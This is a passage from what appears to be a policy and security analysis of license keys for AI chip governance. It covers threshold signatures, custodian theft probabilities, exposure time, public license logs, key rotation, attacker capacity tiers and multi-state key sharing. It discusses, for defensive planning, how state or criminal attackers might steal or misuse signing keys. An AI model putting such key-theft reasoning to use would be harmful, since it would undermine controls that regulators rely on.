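The simpler way is to store three public keys on the chip and have it count valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that skips signatures from unknown signers, counts each signer only once, and accepts the file when it has enough valid signatures. The custodians can use ordinary HSMs and sign at different times, and anyone can see which of them signed. But if one custodian's key leaks and the public keys are part of the circuit, the chip can't stop trusting that key, so the thief needs only one more key from then on.

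With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key, and each custodian holds a share of the matching private key. Each custodian uses their share to make a partial signature, and two partial signatures combine into one that the chip can verify like any ordinary signature. The custodians never have to assemble the private key, and they can replace their shares without changing the public key.

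A small example shows how. Let the private key be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. (A real key would be a number of about 256 bits.)

1. Pick a random multiplier, such as 3, and give custodian number x the share 7 + 3x. The three custodians get 10, 2 and 5.
2. One share reveals nothing, because for every possible key there is a multiplier that would have produced that share. Two shares are enough to find the key. For example, twice the first share minus the second is 20 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7.
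3. To reissue the shares, pick another multiplier, such as 4, and add 4x to each. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6. Twice the first minus the second is now 6 − 10 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11, so the key hasn't changed.
4. A thief who stole the first custodian's old share (10) and the second's new one (also 10) would calculate 20 − 10 = 10, which is the wrong key.

Reissuing helps only if the thief hasn't already obtained two shares from the same period, because those give him the key. The custodians also have to destroy their old shares, because two forgotten backups from the same period would be as useful to a thief as two current shares.

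Threshold signatures are harder to run. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on the custody of digital assets, points out that the firmware of ordinary HSMs can't calculate partial signatures. An authority would need custom firmware or have to keep the key shares on less protected computers. The paper also discusses keeping the whole key in one HSM that signs only after enough approvers have signed the request. This works with existing equipment and resembles how ICANN holds the internet's root key, but the whole arrangement then depends on that one device.

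Petrie's 2025 design could require licenses to be signed so quickly that the custodians would be automatic servers, with no person looking at individual licenses. If all three servers relied on the same list of registered chips, an intruder who added a smuggled chip to the list could get all three to sign for it.

### How much a second signer helps

The benefit of a two-of-three rule depends on how often custodians lose their shares and how often they lose them for the same reason. Nobody has measured either rate, so the figures here are only illustrative.

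Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance each year of losing its share to the same thief, and the three losses are independent. The chance that the thief gets at least two shares is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. A single custodian with the whole key would have a 5% chance of losing it.

Now suppose all three custodians use the same model of HSM, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds a flaw that exposes every share. The chance of losing the key becomes

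1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.00725) = 0.027,

or about 2.7%. Most of the risk now comes from the shared flaw, and adding more custodians would hardly reduce it. A three-of-five rule would cut the risk from separate thefts to about 0.1%, but the total would still be 2.1%.

Using different equipment at each site would help more. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of security requirements, includes NIST's advice to use diverse technologies so that one flaw or one compromised supplier doesn't affect everything. NIST also warns that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Three custodians with three kinds of HSM would need three sets of procedures and staff trained on each.

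A thief could also collect shares over several years. If each custodian has a 5% risk of losing its share in any year, it has a 40% chance of losing it at some point in ten years. If the custodians never reissue their shares, the thief has about a 35% chance of getting at least two in that time, even without a shared flaw. Reissuing them every year lowers that chance to about 7%. This is a strong argument for using threshold signatures rather than several permanent public keys, because custodians cannot reissue a key that is part of a circuit.

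Requiring all three custodians to sign would reduce the annual risk of theft to about 0.01%, but licensing would stop whenever any one of them was unavailable. If each were unavailable 5% of the time, licensing would stop 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% under the two-of-three rule.

### How long a theft could do damage

A thief with the license key can keep chips running until the authority finds out, replaces the key, and waits for the last forged licenses to run out. The total exposure E is therefore

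E = D + R + L,

where D is the time to detect the theft, R is the time to replace the key on the chips, and L is the longest license the thief can make valid.

For example, suppose the authority discovers the theft after 180 days and replaces the key 90 days later, and the chips accept licenses of up to 14 days. The exposure is 180 + 90 + 14 = 284 days. Halving the detection time would shorten the exposure by 90 days, compared with 7 days for halving the maximum license length. If the key is permanent, R is the remaining life of the chip and the other two terms hardly matter.

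L depends on the limit built into the chip, not on the length of the licenses the authority usually issues. Even if the authority only issues two-week licenses, a thief with the signing key can write a ten-year license if the chip will accept one. If the chip accepts several licenses in advance, L is their combined length, so the chip needs a limit on the total allowance it can hold at once.

L can also be longer than it looks if the chip measures its allowance by work done instead of time elapsed. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could leave such a chip idle to save its allowance for later, and they suggest requiring usage reports.

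Licenses that expire quickly let an authority cut off a chip quickly, but they don't help until the authority detects that a signing key has been stolen, because the thief can keep signing new ones. They also require more signatures and make an interruption in licensing more dangerous. Delivering them is a burden for data centers kept offline for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, so that licenses could come in without letting data out.

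Detection time is likely to be the largest term and is the hardest to control. RAND wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most well-resourced attackers who hide inside a network (advanced persistent threats) go undiscovered for years. If the authority took two years to detect the theft in the example, the exposure would be 834 days.

### A public log of licenses

An authority could detect forgeries sooner if it published every license in a log that anyone could copy. Each license would come with a receipt signed by the log's operator, and chips would refuse licenses without one. A thief with only the license key would have to enter his forgeries in the log, where auditors could find them. Google's Chrome browser already requires similar receipts for website certificates.

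Auditors could compare the log with the register of chips. If the log showed 1% more licensed computing than a million registered chips could have done, about 10,000 unregistered chips might be running.

The log's operator would need a separate signing key, kept where the same thief couldn't reach it, and each chip would have to check an extra signature. Competitors could also see from the log how much computing each company was doing. The authority could publish only hashes of the licenses and let auditors see the rest, but then fewer people could check the licenses.

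A log can't prove that a custodian hasn't signed anything in secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, whereas proving that none exists would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's key in a device that adds a serial number to everything it signs, which could stop a party from secretly approving two conflicting updates, though they leave the details to further research. This would help against a dishonest custodian who has to use the device, but not against a thief who has copied the key, because he can sign with any serial number.

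### Replacing a key and surviving its loss

The authority could shorten R by giving each chip a permanent recovery key used only to approve license keys. The authority would use the license key all day but would need the recovery key only a few times a year, so several custodians could meet to use the recovery key, as ICANN's volunteers do with the root key.

The chip would then need writable memory for the current license key. The 2,000 antifuse bits that Petrie allows for a license counter would hold seven 256-bit hashes of replacement keys. But writable memory would bring back the risk of errors and tampering that led him to build the public key into the circuit.

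Owners with forged licenses would refuse to load a new key, so the approval of each license key has to expire. Petrie and colleagues propose updating flexHEG firmware every three months, which could achieve this. A simpler chip could count the work it had done under one license key and, after three months' worth, stop until it received approval for the next key.

Scheduled replacement also limits the damage from a theft that nobody detects. If chips changed keys every three months, a stolen license key could keep each chip running for at most about three more months, plus the length of one license. To continue after that, the thief would have to steal the next key too, which he might do if the authority hadn't found out how he got the first. Honest owners would have to load four approvals a year.

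The recovery key would become the most valuable key in the system, because a thief who had it could approve his own license key, and the authority could not replace the recovery key. The case for having one is that it can be kept in a vault, where it is easier to protect than a key on a busy server. It needs at least as many custodians as the license key, preferably with different equipment.

The authority also has to avoid losing its keys. If it lost the license key, the custodians of the recovery key could approve a new one. If it lost the recovery key, every chip would stop at the next scheduled change. Petrie's encrypted backups protect against this, though someone has to keep the password or key that decrypts them. With threshold shares, the authority needs fewer full copies of the key. If a fire destroyed two shares in a three-of-five scheme, the remaining custodians could issue new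 ones. The custodians should regularly prove that they still have their shares, as ICANN's recovery key share holders do each year.

Finally, the authority should practice replacing keys before it has to do so in an emergency. Microsoft stopped changing its consumer keys after the process contributed to an outage, and ICANN made its first replacement a year late because it couldn't tell which resolvers were ready. Batch keys would make practice less risky, because the authority could start with one batch of 10,000 chips and fix any problems before changing the keys of the other 990,000. Some honest owners' chips would probably stop working during these exercises, so the authority might have to pay compensation.

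### What attackers could afford

How much protection the keys need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity (OC), which RAND first published in 2024.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
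| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, with state support | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years, with state support | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

An attack on a license key could be worth far more than it costs. If unlocking a smuggled H100 adds up to $30,000 to its value, unlocking 10,000 of them could add up to $300 million, or 30 times the budget of an OC4 operation. States may also spend far less on one more operation than the budgets in the table because, as RAND points out, they reuse tools and access they already have.

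An authority should therefore expect at least OC4 attacks. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year, so a foreign agency could go after the license key without making it a top priority. The 5% annual risk in the earlier example may be too low for a custodian facing such attackers. A major state that wanted to defeat an AI treaty could justify an OC5 operation.

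The cheaper attacks still matter. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They were considering the theft of AI companies' research secrets, which are easier to steal than a key in an HSM. But getting Clevo's private keys took no skill, because they were in files anyone could download.

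Petrie designed his security blocks mainly against a secret private project with $1 billion. Such a project would have an OC5 budget but lack a state's legal cover and intelligence access. It would have little reason to spend its money on microscopes if it could bribe two custodians instead.

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers: companies, well-funded private groups and states. He argues that the hardware is secure enough if breaking it costs companies and private groups more than complying, and if a state's tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This is a sensible standard for physical attacks, which take separate work on each chip. Neither condition holds when a license key is stolen, because the thief can use it on every chip that accepts it without leaving marks. Keys therefore need stronger protection than the chips.

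Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that defending against OC4 and OC5 would require isolated buildings, government-style background checks and perhaps help from security agencies. An authority might have to rely on one country's intelligence services to keep out another's.

### Who should hold the keys

Whoever controls the license key can stop other people's chips as well as let them run. The table compares the main options.

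| Who holds the key | Who could block licenses | Who could issue them without the others | Who could be coerced, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker | The chipmaker | The chipmaker | The chipmaker, by its home government, extortionists or large customers |
| One government | That government | That government | Chip owners and other countries, by that government |
| The chipmaker and one government, both signing | Either | Neither | The chipmaker, if it is based in that country |
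| Several states, all signing | Any one of them | None | The other states, by any one that refuses to sign |
| Several states, by majority | A group large enough to prevent a majority | Any majority | The minority, by the majority |
| Several states, any one signing | Only all of them together | Any one of them | Chip owners, only if all the states agree |

A chipmaker already knows how to sign firmware for millions of devices, but it profits from selling chips and may lose customers by refusing licenses. A single government holding the keys would avoid that conflict and could act quickly, but foreign buyers would have little reason to trust it, just as a German bank would have had little reason to trust a Clipper phone. Ansari considers this a political obstacle that better engineering can't remove, because many states will not accept a remote off-switch controlled by one country. He notes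 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, has no power to shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

Joint custody by a chipmaker and its home government would protect against a careless employee at either, but not against the government itself. RAND warns that organizations are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A third domestic custodian, such as a court or an auditor, would make abuse harder to hide but wouldn't reassure a foreign buyer much.

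Any joint arrangement also has to cover the firmware key if the license check is in firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design.

Sharing a key among states would give each some protection from the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues mention licenses signed by any one of a set of governments, by a majority, or by all of them. If any one of three states can issue a license, no state can shut down another's chips, but a thief needs only one key. With the same illustrative 5% annual risk per custodian, the chance that at least one key is stolen in a year rises to 14%. If all three must sign, a thief is very unlikely to get every key, but any state can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

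Aarne and Petrie examine this problem for flexHEG, in which states would sign updates to the rules that chips enforce. They think each major state would insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise approve rules that slowed down the type of chip it mainly used. Smaller states could share one vote. But if every update expires after a few months, any state with a veto could threaten to stop all the chips by blocking the next update. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way to run its own chips without updates.

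The proposed solution is to require all the states to sign new rules, but to let a majority, or even one state, extend the current ones. A disagreement over new rules would then leave the current ones in force.

This would let a state cheat by agreeing to stricter rules, then secretly signing an extension of the old ones and using it in some of its own data centers. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes that harder, but lets states threaten to block one again. With three states, requiring two signatures would let any two of them make demands of the third. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a cheating state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit.

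The best choice depends on the purpose. For American export controls, splitting control two-of-three among the regulator, the chipmaker and an independent body would protect better against theft than a single holder, and all three would answer to the same legal system. It would not protect foreign buyers from the United States, and selling it to them as if it did would be misleading. For a treaty between rivals, separate rules for changing and continuing seem more promising than a single threshold. Each state would still have to accept that a few others could together stop its chips. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing that power.

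### How long a signature method lasts

All these precautions assume that nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. If someone could, shares and HSMs would not protect the private key, because the attacker would need only the public key, which every chip contains. Batch keys would help a little, because the attacker would have to repeat the calculation for each batch.

A method built into a chip might have to last a decade after engineers choose it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The new chips would then stay in use for years. Hardware built for one method usually can't switch to another, and Ansari notes that the hardware has to be replaced if the method becomes obsolete.

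In that time a method can weaken gradually or fail all at once. RSA has weakened gradually. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers and challenged people to factor them, as Scientific American recounts. The record set in February 2020 was 829 bits. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry for one of the prime factors, records that Eric Lu broke it by factoring the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. The record therefore rose by 33 bits in six and a half years. Lu gave very few details of his method when he announced the result.

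The 2,048-bit keys that NIST requires are much stronger. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key, the size of RSA-260, gives about 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes roughly as much work as trying 2^74 keys. The same kind of estimate gives about 80 bits for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 2^36, or 69 billion, times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Designers can allow for gradual progress in factoring by choosing longer keys.

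The sudden failure of a signature method is harder to plan for. Rainbow, a method meant to resist quantum computers, was a finalist in NIST's process for choosing new standards. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) showed how to calculate the private key from the public key for one proposed version, in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. NIST did not select Rainbow when it chose its first new standards that year.

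If a chipmaker had already built that version of Rainbow into the license check of a million chips, the only complete fix would have been to replace the chips.

An OC1 attacker has enough time and money to run the attack, though finding it took an expert. A group that found such a weakness in a chip's license check might prefer to use it quietly.

Neither result breaks ECDSA, the method in Petrie's main 2025 design, though a large enough quantum computer would. Experts have had less time to study the newer quantum-resistant methods that could replace it. Petrie therefore suggests using several methods on the same chip. If each of three methods protected a third of the blocks, someone who broke one method could unlock only that third, and the chip would still produce wrong results.

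Using several methods would also make the chip easier to disable by accident, because the authority would need a separate key for each method. With three methods, if the authority permanently lost one key, a third of the blocks would never work again, and the chip would be useless even though the other two keys were safe.
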